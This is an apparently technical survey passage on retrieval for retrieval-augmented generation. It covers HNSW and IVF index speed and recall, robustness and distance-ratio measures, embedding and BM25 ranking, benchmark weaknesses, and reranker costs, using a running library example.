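HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) links each vector to some of its near neighbours, so a search can move from one vector to the next towards the query. The bottom layer contains all the vectors. Each layer above contains a much smaller random selection, so its links cover longer distances. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis describe HNSW as the default vector index in widely used databases, including PostgreSQL and Elasticsearch.

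A search starts at a fixed point in the top layer. It moves to whichever linked vector is closest to the question and repeats this until no link leads closer. It then drops to the next layer and does the same from there. In the bottom layer, the search keeps a list of the closest vectors found so far and follows the links of each in turn, adding any that are closer than the farthest on the list. It stops when the list no longer improves. If a search follows the links of 100 vectors and each has 32 links, it calculates at most 3,200 distances in that layer, compared with 9.2 million for a full scan.

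Increasing the length of the list, called efSearch, improves search recall but slows the search. With a longer list, the search explores more side routes, so it is less likely to stop at a vector that is closer to the query than all its neighbours but still far from the best one. When the software builds the graph, M limits the number of links per vector, and efConstruction controls how thoroughly the software looks for good links. More links help up to a point, but they use more memory and make the index slower to build.

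Each step of a graph search depends on the one before and reads from a different place in memory, so computing a distance takes longer than in a scan, which reads memory in order. This may be why one-bit vectors sped up IVF considerably in Chen and colleagues' test but left HNSW's speed unchanged. HNSW was still about three times as fast as IVF. They also tested locality-sensitive hashing, an older method that puts similar vectors into the same bucket. At a search recall of 0.9, it was slower than scanning every vector.

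### How fast the indexes are

Public benchmarks plot queries per second against average search recall. The figures below come from Wang and colleagues, who ran 16 threads on a server with two 24-core processors and kept all the indexes in memory. DiskANN and Zilliz are graph indexes related to HNSW. The last column estimates how long one thread works on a query, calculated by dividing 16 by the throughput.

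| Index | Store | Average search recall, ten results | Queries per second | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaNN | 8.8 million text passages | 0.90 | 25,054 | 0.6 ms |
| DiskANN | 8.8 million text passages | 0.96 | 14,606 | 1.1 ms |
| ScaNN | 10 million images | At least 0.85 | About 30,000 | 0.5 ms |
| Zilliz | 10 million images | At least 0.85 | About 80,000 | 0.2 ms |

Throughput matters to a service with thousands of simultaneous users, but the library's designer cares more about delay. Under a limit of 100 milliseconds, it makes little difference whether the search takes one millisecond or five. In the IVF test, searching 64 clusters took about 5 milliseconds of one thread's time, and searching 1,024 took about 73. A small service whose store fits in memory can therefore use a more thorough setting than one tuned for maximum throughput. However, these benchmarks do not report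 tail latency.

### What an average hides

An index has an average search recall of 0.9 if every query finds nine of its ten true neighbours. It also has an average of 0.9 if nine queries in ten find all of them and the tenth finds none. Wang and colleagues argue that the second index is worse for RAG, because a generator can usually cope with one missing passage but not with ten. They propose counting the queries that reach a chosen minimum, δ:

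Robustness-δ@K = (queries with search recall of at least δ) / (all queries)

With δ = 0.2 and K = 10, a query passes if the index returns at least two of the query's ten nearest vectors. The first index then scores 1.0 and the second 0.9.

Real indexes with the same average recall can differ in how often they find none of the true neighbours. Wang and colleagues set ScaNN and DiskANN to an average recall of 0.9 on MS MARCO. DiskANN found all ten neighbours for 76.6% of queries but none for 4.8%, while ScaNN found none for about 0.9%. On the image store, DiskANN found none for about 2.1% of queries and ScaNN for under 0.03%. Across all four of their datasets, graph indexes found no neighbours for more queries than cluster indexes did at the same average recall.

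The difference comes from how each kind of search fails. A graph search can stop in the wrong region, whereas an IVF search usually opens at least one of the right clusters. Wang and colleagues examined image queries for which the search had found three or fewer of the ten nearest neighbours. Over 41% of the vectors HNSW returned for these queries were outside the 100 nearest, compared with under 2% for IVF.

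Longer searches improve the results for many of these queries. With efSearch at 4,096 and up to 128 links per vector, HNSW found at least three of the ten nearest neighbours for 99.88% of queries, but its throughput fell to 451 queries a second. Fetching 100 candidates for a reranker is less reliable. At ordinary settings, the candidates still did not include the nearest vector in more than half of the severe failures.

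### Distance ratios

Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis object to search recall on different grounds. Because distances bunch together in high-dimensional spaces, a search can replace a true neighbour with a vector almost exactly as close, and search recall counts this as a complete miss. They propose comparing distances position by position:

Ratio@k = (1/k) × Σ (distance to the i-th vector returned / distance to the i-th true neighbour)

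They report the inverse, 1/Ratio@k, which is 1 for a perfect search and falls as the results get farther away. Suppose the two true neighbours of a question are at distances 1.00 and 1.05, and the search misses the first and returns vectors at 1.05 and 1.10. Search recall is 0.5. The ratios of returned to true distance are 1.05/1.00 and 1.10/1.05, which average 1.049, so 1/Ratio@k is 0.95.

Approximate search appears to need much less computation when its accuracy is measured by 1/Ratio instead of search recall. To find the 100 nearest vectors, HNSW needed on average 9.4 times as many distance calculations to reach a search recall of 0.95 as to reach a 1/Ratio of 0.95. On Gist, a set of a million image vectors, the graph that reached a search recall of 0.90 took 18 times as long to build as the one that reached a 1/Ratio of 0.90. The choice of measure hardly changed which method was fastest,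 so it matters more for tuning an index than for choosing one.

But 0.95 is much easier to reach on 1/Ratio than on search recall. Gist has an intrinsic dimension of about 32. If the number of vectors within a given distance grows with the 32nd power of that distance, a search that missed all 100 true neighbours and returned the next 100 would have a search recall of 0 and a 1/Ratio of about 0.96. Whether that result deserves a high score depends on the next 100 passages being as useful as the first 100, and distances alone don't measure that.

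An average of distance ratios can also hide failures. If 5% of queries scored 0.8 and the rest 1.0, the average would be 0.99. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis criticise Robustness-δ@K because someone has to choose δ for each dataset and because it still ignores how close the replacements are. Both objections are fair, but it is still necessary to look at individual queries. Counting the queries whose distance ratio meets a minimum would combine the two measures, but someone would still have to choose the minimum.

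### Do missed neighbours harm answers?

The most direct test is to lower search recall and measure how the answers change. Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, did this with a real graph index and two older generators, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. They shortened the search until its average recall over ten results fell to 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7, and concluded that the effect on answers was minor. The effects found in the other studies range from almost none to very large.

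| Study | How passages went missing | Search recall | What the test scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis | Researchers replaced them with the next-nearest | 1.0 to 0.4 for every question | Similarity to a reference answer, and a grade out of 10 from a language model | Average grade varied by at most 0.07 on the three datasets with human-written answers |
| Leto and colleagues | Graph search stopped earlier | Exact to 0.7 on average | Correct answers, and citations that back them | Citation recall on Natural Questions fell from 55.9% to 49.9% with Mistral |
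| Wang and colleagues | Ordinary errors of several indexes | Exact to about 0.85 on average | Correct answers, judged by a language model | Accuracy fell from 76.7% to 74.9% with ScaNN at 0.90 |
| Quinn and colleagues | Ordinary errors of HNSW | Not reported | Match with the correct answer | Accuracy fell by 14% to 45% with 16 passages |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the missed passages were replaced. At a search recall of 0.4, Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis kept four of the ten nearest passages and replaced the other six with those ranked 11th to 16th. No question lost all its near neighbours or received passages from a distant part of the store, as happens when a graph search goes wrong. The stores were also small, with 3,358 to 78,675 passages. Their result is good evidence that close substitutes do little harm, but it doesn't show that a real index with an average search recall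 of 0.4 would be safe.

Results for individual questions help explain why some tests found flat scores and others found losses. Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer MS MARCO questions and grouped the questions by search recall. At a recall of 0.4, accuracy was over 91% of what an exact search achieved. This fell to 70% at a recall of 0.2 and 40% at 0.1. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis lowered recall only to 0.4, just above the range where accuracy fell steeply. An index with very low recall on many questions can do worse than its average recall suggests. DiskANN needed an average recall of 0.96 to match the accuracy that ScaNN reached at 0.90.

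The choice of score matters too. "Eastbrook Library stopped charging late fees on 1 June 2019" has the wrong date, but it would still score as very similar to the right answer on a measure that compares wording or embeddings. Grading by a language model should catch such errors more often, yet the grade barely changed in Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis's test, so crude scoring can't be the whole explanation. Neither score measures whether the passages support the answer.

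Leto and colleagues asked the generators to cite passages and measured citation recall, the share of statements whose citations support them. On Natural Questions with Mistral, citation recall was six percentage points lower at a search recall of 0.7 than with exact search, a difference well outside the margin of error. With Llama 2, it fell from 28.6% to 25.0%. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need longer answers, the change was smaller and less consistent. Leto and colleagues suggest that several ASQA passages may support the same answer, so losing one matters less.

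Their evidence recall shows why the effects were modest. When search recall fell to 0.7, evidence recall fell from 0.278 to 0.245 on Natural Questions and from 0.387 to 0.361 on ASQA. They call this a 2–3% drop, but those are percentage points. On Natural Questions, the search lost about an eighth of the gold passages it would otherwise have found, much less than the 30% of neighbours it missed, because most of those neighbours weren't gold. The median gold passage ranked 11th in an exact search, just outside the ten that went into the prompt, so a missed neighbour sometimes made room for a gold passage.

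In a separate experiment, Leto and colleagues removed gold passages directly, which did more damage. They started with all the gold passages in the prompt and replaced some with the nearest passages that weren't gold. When evidence recall fell from 1.0 to 0.5, citation recall on Natural Questions dropped from 75.0% to 60.8%. An approximate search is therefore most likely to harm answers when an exact one would have found the evidence. As embedding models improve, an approximate search with the same recall could harm answers more than it did in 2024.

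The large losses in Quinn and colleagues' study are harder to explain. They used efSearch values of 2,048 and 10,000, far above the 30 to 155 with which Wang and colleagues' HNSW index reached a search recall of 0.85 to 0.95 on MS MARCO. Without a search recall for Quinn and colleagues' indexes, readers cannot tell whether the generators were unusually sensitive or the indexes unusually poor. Quinn and colleagues accept that the gap would shrink for data that clusters well. They were also arguing for a hardware device they had designed to speed up exact search.

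Their instructions to the generators may have added to the losses. They told the two Llama 3 models to answer only if "completely sure". A model that followed this instruction would abstain when the evidence was missing, which the test would count as a failure. With 16 passages, accuracy fell by 38% to 45% for the Llama models but by only 14% to 22% for a smaller generator they had trained on the task. If abstention explains part of that difference, some of the lost accuracy came from models declining to answer without evidence, as a designer would want.

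Quinn and colleagues also found that a faster search can make the whole system slower if the designer adds passages to the prompt to make up for the search's errors. With the smaller generator, the more thorough HNSW search with 16 passages gave 3% higher accuracy than the quicker search with 128 passages, and more than twice the throughput. At 100 words per passage, the generator has to process 1,600 words instead of 12,800.

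Accuracy can also understate the harm from approximate search, because a capable model may answer from memory when the search fails. Wang and colleagues looked for this in HotpotQA answers by Qwen3-30B, which could search more than once. With exact search, 233 correct answers relied on the model's own knowledge. That number rose to 258 with HNSW at a search recall of 0.91, but barely rose with IVF at the same recall. When they excluded these answers, accuracy was 55.5% with exact search, 54.2% with IVF and 53.0% with HNSW. The model would not be able to answer from memory if the passages came from a private store that it never saw in training.

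## Accuracy tests of first-stage ranking with embeddings and keywords

At best, an index returns the ranking that the embeddings define, which depends on how the embedding model was trained. Keyword search uses different evidence and sometimes does as well with much less computation. Test scores for both methods vary greatly with the kind of question. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a widely used model from 2025, scored 64 out of 100 on ordinary search questions and 16 on questions that take some reasoning. Unless stated otherwise, scores in this section are nDCG@10 multiplied by 100.

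### How an embedding model learns to rank

Training starts from pairs of a question and a passage that answers it, along with other passages, called negatives, that don't. A program adjusts the model to lower a contrastive loss, usually InfoNCE:

loss = −log [ e^(s(q, p⁺)/τ) / (e^(s(q, p⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(s(q, p⁻)/τ)) ]

Here s is cosine similarity, p⁺ is the answering passage, and the sum runs over the negatives p⁻. The temperature τ is a small number that controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest-scoring passages. When p⁺ outscores every negative by a wide margin, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0.

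In the library example, the March notice had a cosine of 0.60, the fee notice 0.96 and the opening hours 0.80. With τ = 0.1, the fraction is 0.02 and the loss is 3.8. Training pushes each negative away from the question in proportion to its share of the denominator, which is 81% for the fee notice and 16% for the opening hours. A parking notice with a cosine of 0 would have a share below 0.01%, so the model would learn almost nothing from it.

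Developers therefore look for hard negatives, meaning distractors such as the fee notice. They usually mine them by searching the store with an existing ranker and taking the highest-scoring passages not labelled as answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Hard Negatives Hurt* that some of these passages are answers. If the library also had an unlabelled newsletter item giving the date when late fees ended, training would push it away from the question. The risk grows as the ranker used for mining improves.

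Having a language model write the negatives avoids this problem, but the trained model can then learn to recognise the style of generated text, which is easier than judging relevance. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on negatives from simple prompts, the model partly learned this shortcut and scored 0.02 on Natural Questions, compared with 77.15 for mined negatives. Mixing the two gave 74.33. They reached 78.17 by having the language model identify the conditions that make a passage answer the question and write negatives that break one of them, and by adding a loss term that discouraged the shortcut.

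A lower contrastive loss does not guarantee a better ranking, as Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space*. They trained existing models on 4,963 extra queries, using either InfoNCE or a reward based on nDCG@10 and pairwise order. On BRIGHT, the older BGE-M3 model scored 14.5 with the reward and 12.6 with InfoNCE. Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 30.5 and 30.1, a difference within the variation between training runs. It scored 18.7 before this training, so the extra data mattered far more than the choice of loss for this model.

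### Keyword ranking with BM25

BM25 gives a passage points for every query word it contains:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d)(k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁(1 − b + b × |d|/avgdl)]

The sum runs over the words t in the query q, and d is the passage. Each part of the formula has a separate job:

- IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. In a common version, a word found in 10 of 10,000 passages has a weight of 6.9, and a word found in half of them 0.7.
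- f(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and k₁ limits the benefit of repetition. With k₁ = 1.2, three occurrences in a passage of average length count 1.6 times as much as one, and no amount of repetition can count more than 2.2 times as much.
- |d|/avgdl is the passage's length relative to the average. Long passages contain more words by chance, and b sets the penalty for this. With b = 0.75, one occurrence in a passage of twice the average length counts 0.71 times as much as in an average one.

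The fee notice shares five words with the visitor's question, but the March notice shares none, so BM25 gives the March notice a score of zero. Even so, in a study that Tang and colleagues cite, BM25 beat three popular embedding models at finding text for a language model.

BM25 needs no training and no graphics processor. Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues tested it on BRIGHT alongside 13 embedding models in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026). BM25 indexed all the documents in under four minutes, while E5-Mistral, an embedding model with 7 billion parameters, took 40 hours to embed them one at a time. E5-Mistral scored 17.9 and BM25 scored 14.5.

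### Merging the two rankings

A hybrid system runs both searches and has to combine their results, although BM25 scores and cosines are on different scales. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only the ranks:

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (c + rank of d in each list)

*chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026), which describes an assistant for physicists at CERN, gives 60 as the typical value of the constant c. A passage that both methods rank third then scores 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317. A passage that one method ranks first and the other tenth scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307, so it ranks lower. With c = 2 the order would reverse, because a small constant favours a first place from one method over agreement between the two.

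Favoring passages that both methods return can lower the rank of a passage that only one returns. Suppose better training moved the March notice to the top of the embedding list. BM25 still wouldn't return it, so its fused score would be 1/61, or 0.0164. Any passage in the top 61 of both lists would score higher, so the March notice could miss the shortlist even if embedding search alone would have included it.

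Abdallah and colleagues combined BM25 with seven embedding models on BRIGHT. Rescaling both sets of scores from 0 to 1 and averaging them generally worked better than reciprocal rank fusion. Averaging raised the score of BGE, a small model, from 13.7 to 17.2 and that of SFR-Mistral from 18.3 to 23.1. But it lowered GTE-Qwen2's score from 23.3 to 21.3 and ReasonIR's from 24.1 to 21.2, because BM25 promoted unhelpful passages that shared words with the query. Abdallah and colleagues recommend averaging only for models that score below about 20, a threshold based on seven models and one benchmark.

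### Benchmarks and current scores

BEIR is a collection of search datasets from different fields, meant for testing models without training them on each one. *BracketRank* (2026) uses eight of these datasets, including ones on Covid-19 research, news and scientific claims.

MTEB fixes the datasets, tasks and measures so that scores from different developers are comparable, and *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls it the de facto reference leaderboard. According to *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026), the current English version has 41 datasets and seven types of task, including classification and clustering as well as search. The overall score averages all of them, so a model can move up the leaderboard without getting better at search.

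*Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked fourth in a 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard, Google's Gemini Embedding 001 fifth and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B 17th. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) compares models with under a billion parameters. The table gives averages over all tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Numbers per vector | English | Multilingual | Code |
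|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 271 million for text | 768 | 68.5 | 61.4 | 78.7 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 308 million | 768 | 69.7 | 61.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 596 million | 1,024 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 75.4 |
| jina-embeddings-v5-omni-nano | 986 million, including images and sound | 768 | 71.1 | 65.5 | Not given |

EmbeddingGemma 2's small multilingual gain over its predecessor came from classification and matching sentences with their translations, so it is not evidence of better search. Its ten-point gain on code is more relevant because the code datasets test retrieval.

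BRIGHT contains 1,384 real queries in 12 datasets, on subjects from biology to programming. *QReason* (2026) explains that a ranker must infer the connection between query and document, for example by working out the logic of a program. The times in the next table are from Abdallah and colleagues and cover encoding the query and comparing it with every stored vector. The Qwen3 scores are from Liu and colleagues, who did not time queries.

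| Ranker | Parameters | BRIGHT score | Average time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | None | 14.5 | 62 ms, without a graphics processor |
| SBERT | 110 million | 14.9 | 12 ms |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 596 million | 15.1 | Not given |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 4 billion | 18.7 | Not given |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 7 billion | 23.3 | 209 ms |
| RaDeR | 7 billion | 23.5 | 37 ms |
| ReasonIR | 8 billion | 24.1 | 38 ms |
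| Diver-Retriever | 4 billion | 29.4 | 28 ms |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B after extra training | 4 billion | 30.5 | Not given |

Diver-Retriever would leave the library 72 of its 100 milliseconds for reranking, while GTE-Qwen2 would take twice the full budget. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that the specialised models are faster because of their design and shorter inputs. Another possible reason is that GTE-Qwen2 ran on four graphics processors and RaDeR on one, since moving data between processors delays every query. This would explain their memory figures, in which GTE-Qwen2 used 3.5 gigabytes on each processor and RaDeR, which is the same size, used 13.2. The tail latencies are also doubtful, because the average and the 99th percentile are identical to a tenth of a millisecond for eight of the 13 embedding models, which is rare in real timings.

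Small differences between scores from different papers mean little. *Reasoning Quality Matters* gives Qwen3-Embedding-4B 16.3 on BRIGHT, where Liu and colleagues measured 18.7. Most of the gap comes from one dataset about mathematical theorems, on which the two papers report 22.5 and 40.9. The choice of benchmark can also reverse the ranking of two models. Octen-Embedding-4B scores lower than the Qwen3 model on MTEB's English search datasets (61.2 against 64.1) but higher on BRIGHT (17.8 against 16.3).

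In tests by Abdallah and colleagues, a low top score was a weak sign that a search had failed, which makes it an unreliable basis for having the generator abstain. They compared searches that had a gold passage in the top ten with searches that didn't. Depending on the ranker, the successful search had the higher top score 53% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

### Shortening the vectors

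Many recent models let the user keep only the first part of each vector. They are trained with Matryoshka representation learning, which applies the loss to the whole vector and to shorter versions of it, so the first 128 numbers can be used without the rest. Schechter Vera and colleagues measured how much accuracy EmbeddingGemma 2 loses with shorter vectors. The last two columns are estimates for the 9.2 million passages in *RAGMark*, assuming two bytes per number and a memory speed of 256 gigabytes per second.

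| Numbers kept | Code search | Images, video and page scans | Size of store | Time to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 78.7 | 59.0 | 14.1 GB | 55 ms |
| 512 | 77.2 | 58.4 | 9.4 GB | 37 ms |
| 256 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 4.7 GB | 18 ms |
| 128 | 71.4 | 45.6 | 2.4 GB | 9 ms |

Keeping only a third of each vector lowers the code search score by 2.5 points and cuts the reading time for an exact scan by two-thirds. Shortening saves much less time in an approximate search that already takes a millisecond, although it still reduces memory use. Encoding the query takes just as long, because the model computes the full vector before the system shortens it. Shortening can also be combined with the vector compression that indexes use.

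Shortening the vectors from 768 numbers to 512 lowered the score for finding database queries from 72.5 to 61.1, about two-thirds of the total drop across the 12 code datasets. Averages can hide a loss this large, so a designer should test shorter vectors on the kind of question users will ask.

### Splitting documents into passages

If the March notice were split from its page heading, "Eastbrook Library ends late fees", the notice would contain the answer but none of the question's words. The heading would match the question without answering it.

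Late chunking addresses this by embedding the page before splitting it. A model that accepts long inputs processes the whole page and produces a vector for each token, then the system averages the token vectors within each passage. The vectors for "pay nothing for overdue books" would then reflect the heading as well. According to Tang and colleagues, this requires one long run of the model per document, before any question arrives. They also describe adaptive methods that choose better places to split, either by asking a language model where the topic changes or by splitting where a model's uncertainty about the text indicates a boundary.

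Unlike these two approaches, doc2query gives BM25 new words to match by adding generated questions to each document before indexing. Contextual retrieval usually adds a short generated description of the source document to each passage. Egan and colleagues report that combining it with further training of the embedding model more than doubled how often the correct document ranked first for the most technical part of the CERN collection. That figure reflects both changes together, and the test questions were machine-generated.

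Abdallah and colleagues compared retrieval from split documents with retrieval from whole web pages on part of BRIGHT. With whole pages, E5-Mistral's score rose from 15.8 to 44.2 and Diver-Retriever's from 28.4 to 48.2. They conclude that splitting is a major bottleneck. But there are far fewer whole pages to choose from, and finding the right page is easier than finding the right paragraph. Much of the gain probably comes from this easier task, because SBERT's score also more than doubled, from 14.6 to 32.8, even though it can process only the first 512 tokens of a page. Whole pages would also make the prompt longer.

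### Rewording the question

Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, tested how changing the wording of questions affects rankings. For each kind of change, they took up to 5,000 questions from each of four datasets. GPT-4o-mini made the questions less formal, harder to read or more polite, and simpler programs added typing errors or translated the questions into Afrikaans and back. Two embedding models then searched with the original and changed questions. The searches were scored by Recall@5, which is based on whether the top five passages contain the answer.

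Altering the questions lowered Recall@5 by an average of 16.7% of its original value for Contriever, an older model, and 13.3% for the newer ModernBERT Embed. Translation lowered it by 19.6%, typing errors by 18.5% and politeness by 6.5%. The largest drop was 40.4%, from 0.25 to about 0.15, for Contriever with informal questions on MS MARCO. ModernBERT's recall fell by 15.6% with the same questions, so the effect of informal wording depends heavily on the model.

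Some of the rewrites changed meaning as well as style. One translation turned the ship "HMS Blankney" into "HMS Blankey", and a search for the wrong name should give different results. Cao and colleagues checked a sample of 250 rewrites by hand and found that about 95% still had the same answer, so changes in meaning can explain only part of the losses. Many of the useful passages were still retrieved but ranked lower. With typing errors, Contriever lost 22.2% of its recall in the top five but 12.0% in the top 100, which is a good reason to pass more candidates to a reranker.

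Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, ran a related experiment with BM25 and a Wikipedia store. They made ten paraphrases of every test item and counted the items for which BM25 retrieved different documents for at least two versions. They grouped the items by how consistently 16 language models answered them. In the Wiki-FACTOR dataset, the retrieved document changed for 24% to 29% of the items that a model consistently got right, and for 69% to 75% of those on which its answer kept changing. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, the document changed for at least 80% of items in every group.

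These shares are high partly because one paraphrase out of ten with a different result is enough to count, and a different document may be just as good. Ganesh and colleagues didn't check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. The Wiki-FACTOR pattern still fits their explanation that unstable retrieval makes answers unstable, although obscure subjects could cause both kinds of instability.

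A retriever that scores well on the original queries can become less accurate when they are reworded. When Abdallah and colleagues replaced words in BRIGHT queries with synonyms, ReasonIR's score fell from 24.1 to 18.7, while GTE-Qwen2's rose from 23.3 to 24.5.

Rewording queries can also help. When GPT-4 expanded the queries with its own reasoning, BM25's score rose from 14.5 to 27.0 and Diver-Retriever's from 29.4 to 32.3. The expansion supplied words that the original questions lacked. Abdallah and colleagues report that it added 14 milliseconds to BM25's search time, but this excludes the time GPT-4 needed to write more than 650 tokens per query, which would far exceed the library's time limit.

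### Weak points of the benchmarks

Relevance labels are incomplete because nobody can read millions of passages for every test question. A ranker that puts the library's unlabelled newsletter item first would get no credit for a correct result. The mining problem Zhang and colleagues describe suggests this penalty grows as rankers improve, because better rankers find more of the unlabelled answers.

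Models may also have been trained on benchmark text. Schechter Vera and colleagues excluded models trained on more than 25% of the test data but allowed smaller overlaps. Training on similar material is harder to rule out. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-Embedding-4B extra contrastive training, its score on BRIGHT's biology questions rose from 17.2 to 48.5, but its score on programming puzzles fell from 21.2 to 15.2. They suggest the unevenness may partly reflect how closely each dataset resembles the training data. The average of 30.1 is therefore a poor predictor of the model's accuracy on a store of passages about another subject.

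Rewording a test's texts partly checks whether models score well because they have seen those texts before. Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, had a language model rephrase, lengthen or shorten the texts in 19 English datasets covering search and other tasks. Scores for 11 embedding models fell by 4.6 points on average, and using a larger model generally did not eliminate the drop. The drop could come from familiarity with the original texts or from the sensitivity to style that Cao and colleagues found.

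Many labels record whether a passage would be relevant to a person, who can read on if it lacks a needed detail, whereas a generator has only what is in the prompt. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B's query encoder twice, once to improve nDCG alone and once to improve both nDCG and the generator's answers. Across seven question sets, the top ten passages contained the answer for 56.3% and 56.4% of questions, respectively, while the generator's exact-match accuracy was 32.3% and 33.0%. The accuracy difference is small and comes from one training run of each encoder, but checking only whether the top ten contained the answer would not have revealed it.

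## Accuracy and speed tests of rerankers

If the first stage ranks a useful passage 40th, a reranker may still move it into the prompt. In most tests, reranking a short list of candidates improves its order. Reranking a longer list takes more time and can give worse results, sometimes worse than no reranking. The time also depends heavily on the model. On one graphics processor, scoring 100 long passages takes a very small reranker a few hundredths of a second at best, and an 8-billion-parameter language model about six seconds. Scores in this section are again nDCG@10 multiplied by 100 unless stated otherwise.

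### The cross-encoder

A cross-encoder processes the question and one passage together and gives each of their tokens a vector. In every layer, a step called attention recalculates each token's vector as a weighted mixture of information from the others. The vector for "overdue" in the March notice can therefore include information from "late fees" in the question. After the last layer, the model converts its vectors into one relevance score.

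Developers train this score with one of three kinds of loss. A pointwise loss treats every pair of question and passage as a yes-or-no problem. A listwise loss compares the scores of a whole group of passages with their labels. A pairwise loss such as RankNet uses the score s⁺ of a relevant passage and the score s⁻ of an irrelevant one:

loss = log(1 + e^(s⁻ − s⁺))

If the March notice scores 2 and the fee notice scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Whichever loss the developers choose, the trained cross-encoder scores each passage without information about the other candidates.

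### Late interaction

Late interaction, the method behind ColBERT, keeps one vector per token instead of one per passage. The system computes the passage's vectors in advance. When a question arrives, it finds the most similar passage token for each question token and adds up these best matches:

MaxSim(q, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the vector of the question's i-th token and pⱼ the vector of the passage's j-th token. With invented similarities, four words of the library visitor's question might match like this:

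| Question word | Best match in the March notice | Similarity | Best match in the fee notice | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| when | 2024 | 0.7 | day | 0.3 |
| stop | nothing | 0.6 | stops | 0.9 |
| late | overdue | 0.8 | late | 1.0 |
| fees | pay | 0.7 | fees | 1.0 |
| Total | | 2.8 | | 3.2 |

The word "overdue" raises the March notice's score, although the question uses "late". The fee notice still scores higher because MaxSim matches each word separately, so the "stops" in "stops charging at £5" raises its score. A cross-encoder can use the whole phrase to identify it as a limit on the fee.

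MaxSim needs little computation but a lot of storage. For a question of 20 tokens and a passage of 500, with 128 numbers per vector, it takes 1.3 million multiplications, thousands of times fewer than even a small cross-encoder needs. At two bytes per number, the passage's vectors fill 128 kilobytes, 83 times as much as a single 768-number embedding.

Late interaction may be better at ordering passages than at finding them. In *Inferential Question Answering*, Mozafari, Zamani and colleagues (2026) compared five first-stage methods on a Wikipedia store. ColBERT, which uses late interaction, ranked a relevant passage first for 60.5% of questions, compared with 53.5% for BGE, the best single-vector model on most measures. BGE did slightly better at placing a relevant passage in the top 100, at 94.3% of questions compared with 92.9% for ColBERT. A designer could therefore use single-vector search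 to pick the candidates and ColBERT's MaxSim scoring to reorder them, which also avoids searching the much larger set of token vectors.

### Language models as rerankers

A general-purpose language model can also rank passages. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) sorts such methods into pointwise, pairwise and listwise. These terms now refer to how many passages go into one prompt, not to the training loss.

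With one passage per prompt, the program can ask whether the passage is relevant and use the probability of the answer "True" as the score. Another method, which *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) derives from Bayes' rule, measures how well the passage predicts the question:

score(q, p) = (1/|q|) × Σ log P(qₜ | q₁ … qₜ₋₁, p)

|q| is the number of tokens in the question, and qₜ is the t-th token. If all passages are equally likely beforehand, the passage that makes the question most probable is also the most probable source of the question. The method would probably favour the library's fee notice, since "Eastbrook Library" and "late fees" are easy to predict from it.

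In a pairwise prompt, the model chooses the better of two passages. Comparing every pair among 100 candidates takes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 prompts. A sorting procedure needs only about 660, but many of them have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

A listwise prompt contains many passages, and the model writes out their identifiers in order of relevance. If the passages don't all fit, the program moves a window up the list from the bottom. *Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) used windows of 20 passages and moved them up 10 places at a time. For 100 candidates, the first call orders the passages ranked 81st to 100th, the next orders those ranked 71st to 90th, and so on up to the top 20. This takes (100 − 20)/10 + 1 = 9 calls, which have to run in sequence because the ten best passages in one window go into the next.

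The windows overlap, so the model processes most passages twice. *Rerank Before You Reason* (2026) reports an average of about 1.6 times per passage for 50 candidates and 1.8 for 100. The ranking the model writes can also be unusable, for example because it repeats an identifier. When Jacob and colleagues reranked 100 candidates with GPT-4o-mini, the ranking was unusable in about 5% of cases, mostly because the model judged none of the passages relevant. Their program then kept the first-stage order for that window.

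### What it costs to score 100 candidates

A language model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token it processes. The time to score the candidates is therefore about

time = 2 × parameters × candidates × tokens per candidate / operations per second

An Nvidia A100 processor has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second. The table assumes that the program runs at 40% of this speed and that each candidate has 500 tokens. The last column uses the 65 milliseconds that the library had left for reranking.

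| Parameters | Operations for 100 candidates | Time for 100 candidates | Candidates in 65 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 2.2 trillion | 0.02 s | About 370 |
| 600 million | 60 trillion | 0.5 s | 13 |
| 8 billion | 800 trillion | 6.4 s | 1 |

Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *RenderRank*, use a fuller estimate for a single passage:

F(n) = 4Lh[(1 + 1/r)h + f]n + 4Lhn²/r

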